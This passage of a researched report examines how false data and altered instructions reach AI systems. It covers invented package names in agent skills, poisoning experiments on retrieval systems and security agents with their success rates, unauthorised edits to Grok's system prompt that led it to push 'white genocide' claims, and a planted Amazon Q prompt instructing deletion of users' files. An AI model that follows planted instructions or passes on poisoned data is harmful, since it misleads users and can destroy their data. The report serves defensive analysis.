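However, react-codeshift has existed since January 14, 2026, so a check that only tests whether the name is registered would now approve the faulty skill. It would also have approved the skill if an attacker had registered the name. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI, the main Python registry. One of them, tabula, formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDFs needs tabula-py.

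A better check also covers who published the package, what it does and when it first appeared. The date would be especially useful here, because a package created in January 2026 can hardly be the one intended in a skill from October 2025.

A named reviewer would probably have caught the error by running each command or looking up each package. Reading the text would not have been enough unless the reviewer knew the React tools well. Naming a reviewer for each skill would at least have made someone responsible for these checks, which are easy to overlook when 47 files arrive in one commit.

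Users can also protect themselves with `npx --no-install`, which runs only programs already on the machine. The faulty instruction would then fail even after somebody registered the name. Eriksen also advises developers to list the tools they need as dependencies instead of relying on npx to fetch them.

Signing the October commit would not have helped, because the signature would have covered the wrong name too. Hash pinning would have preserved that name in every copy. Jia and colleagues recommend recording each copy's source and version, which would not have caught the error but would have helped owners find the correction.

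### How common invented names are

Nobody appears to have measured how often skills name packages that don't exist. Li and colleagues looked for other flaws. The tool Jia and colleagues used ignores packages mentioned only in passing unless the registry contains them, so it would miss many invented names.

Eriksen eventually registered 128 unpublished names found in documentation and scripts. This count doesn't measure how common such names are, and people probably made many of the errors. The three most downloaded names, which accounted for 79% of the downloads, appeared to be real tools' command names mistaken for their package names. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar weakness in 121 skills, which linked to seven GitHub repositories whose names an outsider could have taken over.

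*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives better figures for models' answers to programming questions. Churilov collected 199,840 answers from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. At that rate, a batch of 47 answers would include one or two with an invented name, and Eriksen found at least two skills with invented names in the October commit. The comparison is loose because skills are often longer than answers and Churilov did not count npx commands, but it gives no reason to think this batch was unusually bad.

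Attackers could also predict some of the names, since all five models invented the same 104 names. But people registered only 25 (1.1%) of the study's 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless placeholders like Eriksen's. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test.

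## Experiments that put false entries into a knowledge base

No one could tell from download counts how many agents had acted on the name react-codeshift. In an experiment, researchers can plant a false statement themselves, ask questions about it and count the wrong answers. Most researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of test questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending largely on what else the model could read and what it already knew.

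### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, argued that a false passage has to meet two conditions to change an answer. Let D be the knowledge base, Γ the set of false passages that the attacker adds, Q the question and R the attacker's chosen answer. A false passage P must then satisfy both of these:

1. Retrieval: P is among the k passages in D ∪ Γ that score highest for Q.
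2. Generation: the model answers R when it reads P together with Q.

The conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question scores very high in the search but gives the model no answer to copy. The researchers therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one to score high in the search and one to supply the answer.

The researchers tested the attack on three sets of factual questions, with knowledge bases of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. They picked 100 questions from each set, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and added five false passages per question. The system retrieved five passages for every question. An attack counted as a success if the chosen wrong answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. The researchers also checked the replies of five models by hand and got success rates within five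 percentage points of those measured by this rule. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of the questions, even though the attacker could not query the model or the retriever.

Results for weaker versions of the attack show why both conditions matter. These are for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, a standard question set whose knowledge base comes from Wikipedia:

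| What the added passages did | False passages among those retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the question but gave no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Gave the false answer with no help for the search | 48% | 69% |
| Did both | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, another of the three datasets, passages that only stated the false answer made up 99% of those retrieved, and the attack succeeded every time.

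PoisonedRAG inserted five false passages and the retriever returned five passages, so the model usually received only false text. The paper showed that a handful of passages can outrank millions of others, but it hardly tested whether a model would follow a false passage over a true one.

### One false passage among true ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack called CorruptRAG, in which the attacker is limited to one false text per question. Korn (2026) reports in *Architecture Matters* that the attack's two versions succeeded on 95% and 97% of Natural Questions. Korn then tried the stronger-sounding version on systems that might be better at handling contradictions.

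Korn's test, published in May 2026, used 921 questions from Natural Questions, the same 2.7 million passages and GPT-5-mini throughout. Korn kept only questions for which the search already found a correct passage in its top ten, so that most systems would see the truth and the falsehood side by side. The test compared four designs:

- a plain system that searches once and puts ten passages in the prompt
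- an agent that can search again and reword its query
- a debate, in which ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue
- a recursive system, in which the model writes code to work through about 2,600 passages from the relevant articles

Each system was tested with two kinds of false passage. One was an ordinary paragraph containing the wrong answer. The other, from CorruptRAG, was worded to match the question and to cast doubt on sources that gave the right answer. An attack succeeded if the reply conveyed the chosen wrong answer and did not give the correct one. The table's last two columns cover only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The column for the ordinary paragraph also leaves out cases in which the search did not retrieve that paragraph.

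| System | Correct without an attack | Fooled by an ordinary false paragraph | Fooled by CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

An unremarkable false paragraph misled the plain system, which is the usual design, about half the time, even with correct evidence in the same prompt. An agent that could search again did much better and took only a little longer, a median of 11.0 seconds per question against 6.4. The recursive system took 79.5 seconds. It may have resisted better because it reasoned more carefully or because its one false passage sat among thousands, and Korn's design can't separate the two explanations. The debate system failed to settle on an answer for 41.4% of questions even before any attack, so its rates are weak evidence about debate in general.

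All four systems tended to fail on questions with short factual answers (median 15 characters) and did better on questions with longer answers in several parts (median 56 characters). Most entries in a table of doses or tax thresholds would be closer in length to the short answers.

*ToxicRAG*, published in September, reports higher success rates from a single false document, but under conditions that were easier for the attacker. Its documents present the wrong answer as a recent correction to accepted knowledge. The researchers took 100 questions from each of the three sets used in PoisonedRAG and tested four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each reply stated the false claim as true, and a question did not count if the model had already given that answer before the attack. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of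 HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO.

Those figures come from small collections. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages and added 100 false ones, so nearly half the knowledge base was false. HotpotQA had 200 genuine passages and MS-MARCO had 9,139, and the success rate was lowest for MS-MARCO, the largest collection. The researchers also tested HotpotQA with up to 100,000 passages, using one model, and the success rate changed less than CorruptRAG's did.

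The paper ranks ToxicRAG first or equal first in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by margins of up to 11 points. That ranking is uncertain because the attack's results varied by more than those margins between two runs with what appear to be the same settings. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, its success rate was 88% in the main results and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers. PoisonedRAG's method, limited to one document per question, succeeded only 22% to 46% of the time in the same tests, which suggests that much of its original success came from filling the prompt with poisoned documents.

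### Security agents that trusted a false write-up

An agent may act on a wrong answer directly, without having to persuade a reader first. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (June 2026), Park, Choi and Nam studied agents that use public write-ups by other researchers to look for security flaws. They added false write-ups, which took 30 to 60 minutes each to write, to a knowledge base of 8,651 public ones. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the false write-up. Some agents dismissed a real flaw as harmless, and others pursued one that did not exist.

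The targets were 11 practice exercises and 11 real vulnerabilities. Park and colleagues used two generations of Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and checked selected exercises on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In the cross-model comparison, where the agent had no competing write-up to consult, the false claim succeeded in all 23 runs.

Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous real vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library. It accepted false claims about seven of the eight real vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. The exception was a flaw in the database Redis. The model's knowledge of Redis was sufficient for it to reject a claim that an earlier model had accepted.

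Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent could use to refute a claim. If the code it is given contradicts the claim, the agent rejects it. If only background knowledge could refute the claim, the outcome depends on the model. If neither covers the claim, as when it describes how a particular version of another program behaves when it runs, every model they tested accepted it. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers assigned the real vulnerabilities to these levels partly by looking at which claims the agent had accepted, so those cases can't independently confirm it.

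An instruction to separate checkable claims from uncheckable ones cut the agents' acceptance of false entries from 100% to about zero in five exercises. These agents could check claims against each exercise's source code. A pharmacy assistant given the same instruction but no independent source would have to mark every dose in its table as unverified, including the correct ones.

### Adding a record and replacing one

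In all of these experiments the attacker adds text. Someone who can edit an existing record has an easier job, because the search already retrieves the original. Korn's ordinary false paragraphs reached the prompt only about 61.5% of the time in the plain system, which limited their overall success rate to 32.8%. When the search did find the paragraph, the rate was 52.1%. Editing a record avoids most of that loss, since Patil's edits to single numbers barely changed a passage's embedding.

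Editing a row in place also removes the correct value, so nothing contradicts the false one unless the dataset repeats the fact elsewhere. Korn's systems could compare the false paragraph with a correct passage, and even the plain system chose correctly half the time. Park and colleagues had to withhold the correct write-ups from some tests so that the false one stood alone, which an in-place edit does automatically.

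Researchers tend to assume that an attacker cannot edit existing entries, because they picture an outsider posting to a public site. In ToxicRAG, for example, the attacker can add documents but cannot change or delete any. But someone who can commit a new row to a data file in a repository can normally change existing rows too. Zou and colleagues do mention an insider who adds false text to a company's private knowledge base, and that person could often edit existing text as well.

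The same restriction applied in the main study of structured data, *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which attacked knowledge graphs. These store facts as triples, each made up of two things and the relation between them. In the paper's example, the question is which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. Adding one false link from Manchester to England completes a path to "United Kingdom", even though the graph still contains the true facts about the film.

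The attacker could add up to 20 false triples per question, supporting five wrong answers, to a portion of the graph that averaged about 4,200 triples. The attack excluded edits and deletions because many public graphs require extra permission for those. The table gives results for four question-answering methods on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 test questions. An exact match means the system gave all the correct answers and no others.

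| Method | Exact match before | Exact match after | First answer was one of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8% | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | 51.3% | 27.5% | 18.9% |
| GCR | 44.3% | 34.5% | 14.4% |
| G-retriever | 31.9% | 25.9% | 15.0% |

When 20 random false triples were added instead, RoG's score fell only to 40.9%, so the attack's damage came from where the attacker put its triples. The search picked up at least one false triple for more than 90% of the questions. The effect on the answer then depended on the model that wrote it. RoG used a model specially trained on the graph, while GCR passed its candidate answers to a general model, GPT-3.5, which may have identified some as wrong.

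RoG's collapse was less severe than its exact-match score suggests. About half the questions have more than one correct answer, and a single extra wrong one spoils an exact match. The share of questions for which RoG gave at least one correct answer fell much less, from 85.9% to 75.6%. The true triples were still in the graph, so RoG often listed true and false answers together. A user who sees two countries for one film has a reason to check. If Zhao and colleagues had replaced the true triples, RoG would probably have given only false answers to many of those questions, but they did not test this.

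### When a model rejects a false reference

The experiment closest to an in-place edit is *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). The researchers took 1,294 questions with known answers, changed the answer inside the original reference text and gave the altered text to the model. The questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For doses, the researchers multiplied the true figure by factors from 0.1 to 10. The experiment had no search step, so its results concern only the generation condition.

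When the models had answered correctly without the text, Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six, switched to the false value in 31% of cases, GPT-4o in 61% and GPT-3.5 in 63%. The models switched more often when they had assigned a lower probability to the words of their original answer.

Wu and colleagues also found that adding four more documents on similar subjects helped, lowering GPT-4o's rate from 58% to 38% and Claude Opus's from 29% to 24%. But both models became slightly less accurate when the main document was correct.

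All six models are now old. A larger test from November 2026, Lai and Huang's *FutureBench*, used 3,629 questions about dated news events, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. Each model was given a passage supporting a planted wrong answer. The normal prompt said that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. A second prompt told the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy but to use it as the main basis for the answer. The figures are the share of questions on which the model gave the planted answer.

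| Model | Older events, normal prompt | Older events, "check the passage" prompt | Recent events, normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% |

The models could answer at most 10% of the questions about recent events unaided, and they accepted most of the information they were given despite the warning. Applications that ship their own reference data are mostly in this position. In the pharmacy illustration, GPT-5.1's rates would mean about 85 wrong answers a day for older facts and 184 for recent ones.

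The second prompt made every model tested on older events do worse, although it sounds like a safeguard. The harm seems to come from telling the model to trust the passage over its own knowledge. When Lai and Huang gave that instruction on 902 recent questions without asking for any check, five models accepted 96.7% to 97.5% of the planted answers. The March version of Next.js's AGENTS.md gave coding agents much the same instruction.

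A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge worked better. On older events, it recovered at least 82.5% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had lost, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point. It helped little on recent events, where o4-mini still accepted 75.2% of the planted answers, down from 82.3%, and lost some accuracy on true passages.

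Newer models still have this problem. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 followed the supplied text 94.6% of the time, even when its own knowledge was highly certain. Gemini followed the text by default, but did so only 11.8% of the time when prompted for its own knowledge. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), misleading text cut several models' average accuracy on medical questions from 71.1% to 38.0%.

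Developers can't simply tell a model to trust its own answers, though, because it would then also ignore corrections like the clauses in Epstein's benchmark. Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they had the system choose between the model's answers with and without a document. It kept the answer with higher confidence, after adjusting for the model's tendency to be more confident when it had a document. For GPT-4o, the rate at which false texts displaced correct answers fell from 30.4% to 10.7% on their measure, but the rate at which the model kept its own wrong answer despite a correct text rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

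### Why small errors are more dangerous than absurd ones

Wu and colleagues found that models followed a false value less often the further it lay from their own answer. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The correct dose in the reference was 30 mg, but GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It kept to 20 mg when the text was altered to 3, 12 or 300 mg, but answered 45 mg when the text was altered to 45 mg. This example doesn't fully fit the pattern, because 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is, but it shows that a model can reject an extreme error and still accept a moderate one.

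Current models are also less likely to mention an error when it is plausible. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote false documents about psychology, economics and health, using 86 questions that all five of their models could already answer. Each model, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to use a document in a realistic task, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. The models almost always pointed out the conflict with their existing knowledge when the documents were least plausible, but did so about a quarter of the time when the documents were most plausible, otherwise completing the task without comment.

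The models themselves had scored how plausible the documents were, so the finding is partly that models flag what they rate as implausible. An expert might have judged different documents plausible. It matters more in practice that the models put plausible errors into finished work without a warning, and that higher stakes did not consistently make them more careful. In a separate multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning, which many chat programs hide by default, but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

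A model can notice a small error and still defer to it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an arithmetic problem in which one person's weight works out at 498 pounds, with a note that the dataset records it as 497. GPT-5.5 used the recorded figure in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. All three models had detected the mismatch. This is a single example, but the models could calculate the right value from the question, whereas a question about a drug usually doesn't contain the information needed to calculate the correct dose.

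If the correct dose is 40 mg, an automatic check that rejects doses above some limit would stop a false entry of 400 mg but might pass one of 60 mg. The larger error may do more harm to the one patient who acts on it, but it is likely to lead to a complaint and a correction within days, while the smaller error can stay in the table for many releases.

### Chosen questions and packaged data

Nearly all of these studies choose the questions before the attack. In PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, the attacker also knows the question and writes the false text to suit it. Attackers can't fully predict how real users will phrase their questions, so the reported success rates are probably higher than one added passage would achieve in a deployed system. This is less of a problem for an altered row, which needs no tailoring because it comes up for the same questions the true row used to answer.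 The number of those questions varies by row, and a test set of 100 chosen questions can't measure it.

Language models also did much of the marking. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o agreed with a human marker less closely than humans agreed with each other, scoring 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o and the human differed, it leaned towards its own knowledge. Korn's automatic marks matched human ones on 86.5% of the 384 replies compared. Lai and Huang checked their automatic marks only against another model's. Errors of this size could account for differences of a few points, but not for a gap as large as the one between Korn's plain and recursive systems.

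In all of these experiments, the researchers put the false data straight into the search index or the prompt, skipping the commit, review, release and update that data shipped in a software package goes through. Qu and colleagues came closer with their malicious agent skills, but those carried harmful code instead of false facts. The recent studies also don't repeat ClashEval's graded changes to doses. Luo and colleagues screened out numerical errors when choosing their false claims, and only 2.3% of Lai and Huang's false passages came from changing a number. The most direct evidence on a reference table with one wrong figure still comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

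## Unauthorised edits to the instructions of Grok and Amazon Q

Three times in 2025, somebody changed the instructions given to the model in a widely used AI product without permission. Two of the edits affected Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the third affected Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). None of them altered a reference dataset, but they are relevant here because in each case a small edit to fixed text reached the public through a product people already trusted.

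Grok's instructions are in its system prompt, text that the developer puts ahead of every user's message. The model therefore receives any altered line with every question, whereas the altered row in the pharmacy example came up in 0.1% of questions. xAI keeps the prompt on its own servers, so a change takes effect without anyone installing an update. The Amazon Q text reached users' machines the way a bundled dataset does, through a commit that was included in a release.

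### The February change to Grok

In February 2025, users of X, the social network that hosts Grok, noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt, which xAI allowed them to read. The instruction was to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, because they thought it would help. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

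Of the three edits, this one most resembles tampering with reference data. Grok searches for material before it answers, and the new line was an instruction to disregard some of what it found. A user who asked about misinformation on X would have received an answer based on the remaining sources, with no sign that others had been left out.

Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, because open prompts let users catch the problem. But users caught it only after the line was live, and nothing had stopped one employee from adding it.

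Reading the prompt also can't explain every change in Grok's answers. When Fortune asked Grok similar questions for Nolan's article, Grok replied that Musk amplified disinformation. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have adjusted the model itself. Chatbots' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a few tests can't show whether it did.

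### The May change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began raising "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers, in conversations about other subjects. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes a user who asked how often HBO had changed its name. Grok answered correctly and then turned to South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that Grok did the same when a user asked about a baseball player's salary.

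The Decoder credits Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, with documenting the behavior first. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested it by sending Grok a photo from a dog show and asking whether it was true. Grok's reply was about white genocide. Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that the answers kept making nearly identical points, which suggested that someone had written them into Grok's instructions.

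The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. According to Platformer, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting an explanation late on May 15.

VentureBeat reproduces the statement. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that somebody had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, and it promised three measures:

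- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that its automatic systems missed.

In its statement, xAI did not name the person responsible, quote the altered text or explain how the change got past review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. Newsday reports that an employee made the change, which xAI's statement only implies through the second measure.

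Grok's own explanations are weak evidence. Its answer to Fortune was that xAI had instructed it to accept the genocide claim as real. That may accurately describe its prompt, but many of the replies described the claim as disputed. After xAI's statement, Grok's answer to another user was that a rogue employee was to blame, an explanation that may have come from posts on X.

The second measure matters most for preventing another such edit. TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) notes that the May edit was the second unauthorized prompt change xAI had acknowledged in three months. xAI already had a review process in May, but somebody could still change the live prompt without review. To prevent this, the software that updates the prompt has to block any change that a second person has not approved. xAI did not say whether its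 new checks would work that way.

On May 15, Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust and suggested that the figure might have been manipulated for political reasons. The Decoder thinks this may have been a side effect of the unauthorized edit, which reportedly instructed Grok to distrust mainstream accounts. But the prompt that xAI published that day also instructed Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Either version could therefore have led to the false answer, and xAI did not say which one did. By May 21, Grok was citing mainstream academic sources on the subject.

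### Public prompts as a form of review

xAI and Anthropic were two of the few large AI companies that published their prompts at the time, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report from The Verge. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, had argued that every major model's prompt should be visible, with a record of its versions. She welcomed xAI's promise but warned that it might turn out to be "transparency theater".

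xAI's public repository got its first serious test in July 2025. On July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that users had found and criticized a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That week Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, part of a blog about AI software, initially guessed that the cause was this instruction or another in the published prompt, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

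xAI investigated by running experiments, including some that removed parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed. It blamed three different lines. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published history. The public had been reviewing an incomplete copy. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended making it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

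Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could fully explain the behaviour, since other companies' models do not turn racist after a small prompt change. If Bicking is right, the fault lay partly in how xAI had trained or safeguarded the model, and publishing the prompt would not reveal that.

xAI did publish its next changes. One dealt with a case of bad reference material from the web. When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched online, found a viral joke about "MechaHitler" and gave that as the answer. The new instruction told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

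Public review therefore works only if the published text matches the text in use. A dataset inside a package meets this condition more easily, because users have a copy to compare with the repository. But readers must also be able to recognize a fault. Anyone who read the February instruction could tell that it favored Musk and Trump. A wrong dose is harder to spot because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

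Publishing a file helps reveal harmful changes only if people also read it. Grok's prompt was short, famous and politically interesting, so it attracted readers. A table with thousands of drug doses would attract far fewer. The repository for the Amazon Q extension was also public, but a harmful change stayed there for five days.

### An outsider's change to Amazon Q

The Amazon Q extension adds AWS's coding assistant to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. In July 2025 an outsider edited the extension to instruct the assistant to delete a user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the edit.

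AWS's build service, AWS CodeBuild, had an access token, a credential that lets a program work with a repository. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS admits that the token had broader permissions than it should have had. CodeBuild could also be set to run automatically on pull requests from strangers. AWS explains in a second bulletin (2025) that code in such a request could extract the token from the build machine's memory. The outsider obtained the token this way and used it to commit the change directly.

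The outsider gave 404 Media a simpler account. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the outsider submitted a pull request and then received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Some commentators concluded that AWS had reviewed and merged the harmful request. In AWS's account, the outsider had a token with write access and so did not need anyone to accept a pull request. Both accounts could be true if the first request served only to expose the token, but that request is missing from the public record.

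Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the events from GitHub's public records. The outsider committed the changes on Sunday, July 13. One took effect only in production builds, so ordinary tests would not trigger it, and the outsider had copied its description from another contributor's commit. AWS released version 1.84.0, which contained the change, on July 17. It reversed the change about 27 hours later and released a clean version, 1.85.0, early on July 19 UTC. The faulty version had been the latest release for about 31 hours.

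Zenity Labs noticed that three people reviewed the request to remove the harmful code, which was unusual for that repository. The code had apparently reached the main branch without any review.

SC Media reports that the extension had more than 964,000 installations. That is the total since its launch, so it doesn't show how many people received version 1.84.0. AWS's bulletin gives no figure for that version.

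### Why AWS says no harm was done

AWS says that the malicious code reached users but failed because of a syntax error. According to the public vulnerability record, reproduced by Tenable, the added code ran when a user opened the extension, but the error prevented it from calling the Amazon Q tool that would have carried out the instructions. The outsider said that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security.

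The Stack quotes the AWS specialist Corey Quinn, who objected that AWS could not know that nobody had lost data. The instructions would have recorded any deletions only on the user's own machine, which AWS can't inspect. His objection would be fair if AWS had relied on watching customers' systems, but it relied on the code, and an error that prevents the call should prevent it in every copy. AWS's conclusion is probably right, though at first users had no evidence for it except the company's own statement.

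The way AWS disclosed the incident gave critics further grounds for complaint. It published its first advisory at 6 p.m. Pacific time on July 23, about 11 hours after 404 Media's report and more than four days after the clean release. In that advisory, as quoted by SC Media, AWS said only that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification". In the later version, AWS states that it distributed malicious code. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* notes that an earlier warning would have let customers check their computers at once.

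AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and withdrew version 1.84.0. It also published the hash of the bad release, which lets administrators find copies of it. Hash pinning and signatures would not have protected customers who accepted version 1.84.0, because it was an official release.

AWS then changed CodeBuild to make tokens harder to extract from memory. It advised customers not to run automatic builds on requests from people they didn't trust, and to remove write permissions from build credentials unless essential. AWS acknowledged that memory protection alone could not solve the problem, because a build that runs a stranger's code gives that code access to whatever the build can reach.

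The first repair was incomplete. In August 2025 the security company Wiz used a related weakness to take control of another AWS repository. Wiz's *CodeBreach* explains that the new memory protection had missed one process. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) lists four affected repositories. AWS fixed the main fault within 48 hours, replaced credentials, strengthened the protection and audited its other public repositories. It found no sign that anyone except Wiz's researchers had used the weakness.

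Matt Moore of Chainguard, a software security company, told The Stack that branch protection, mandatory signed commits or short-lived credentials might have prevented the Amazon Q attack. Branch protection can require a review before a change enters the main code, and a signature requirement can block someone who has stolen a token but not a signing key. Either could fail if the stolen token can also change the repository's rules. Attackers can also steal the right to publish releases, as they did at TanStack in 2026.

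Some of the public evidence has disappeared. Zenity Labs used GH Archive, an independent record of activity on GitHub, to recover deleted posts, but could not find the request that exposed the token. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, asked AWS when the outsider had taken the token, what it could do and how AWS had discovered the theft. AWS answers these questions only partly in its bulletins. It says it found the misuse while investigating a report about CodeBuild from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but it doesn't explain what led it to the altered code.

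### Why a wrong figure would be harder to notice

The edits came from different people and took different routes, but each had some feature that made it easy to recognize.

| | Grok, February | Grok, May | Amazon Q, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | An employee, according to xAI | An unnamed person, reportedly an employee | An outsider with a stolen token |
| Route | A change to the live prompt that nobody else had approved | A change to the live prompt that bypassed review | A direct commit, then an official release |
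| How it came to light | Users read the prompt | Users saw strange replies | AWS investigated a report about its build service |
| Time to discovery | Not reported | Hours | At most about five days after the commit |
| What gave it away | An instruction that plainly favored two people | The same topic in unrelated conversations | Instructions to delete files and cloud resources |

The May edit was the most conspicuous because readers did not need to know anything about South Africa to see that the subject did not belong in an answer about baseball. Grok also posted its replies in public, where people could compare them. Golbeck suspected that a mistake in writing the instruction made the response appear far more often than intended. If it had appeared only when someone asked about South Africa, fewer people would have seen it, and some might have taken it for the model's ordinary answer.

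Nobody appears to have discovered the Amazon Q edit from the assistant's behavior, since the syntax error kept it from working. But the purpose of the text was obvious to any engineer who opened the file, and an automatic scanner could have searched for similar commands.

A single altered dose is hard to notice in both the model's answers and the repository. It appears only when someone asks about that medicine, usually in a private conversation, and the answer is on the right subject and in the expected form. In the repository, it is only a changed number. A number also has no syntax to get wrong, so an attacker's mistake is unlikely to make the change harmless.

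People noticed when Grok questioned the figure of six million Jewish deaths in the Holocaust because it is one of the best-known numbers in modern history. Hardly anyone has memorized the maximum dose of an uncommon medicine or last year's threshold for a minor tax, so people are less likely to notice a wrong answer about either.

Round-the-clock monitoring, xAI's third measure, would also work much less well against such an error. In the pharmacy example, the application gives 180 wrong answers among 200,000 each day. Staff who checked 100 random answers a day would have about a 9% daily chance of seeing a wrong one, and they would have to look up the dose to recognize the error. In May, a sample of 100 Grok replies would almost certainly have exposed the problem without anyone having to look anything up.

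Checking who made each change is more promising. AWS advised customers to search their repository logs for unusual use of the credentials they had given to CodeBuild. This method doesn't depend on what an edit contains, so it can reveal an altered dose as easily as a command to delete files. But somebody must first suspect that the credentials have been stolen, and the method is much weaker against an insider, whose changes are expected in the log.

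## The xz Utils backdoor and the review of data files

xz Utils is a free set of compression tools found throughout Linux. In February 2024, one of its trusted maintainers deliberately published a release with a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in. According to an analysis cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz Utils. The case involved no language model or reference dataset, but the maintainer hid most of the code in data files, which reviewers still find hard to check.

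### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils for years as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch on October 29, 2021, and went on to contribute other useful work. From April 2022, other accounts complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people to pressure Collin.

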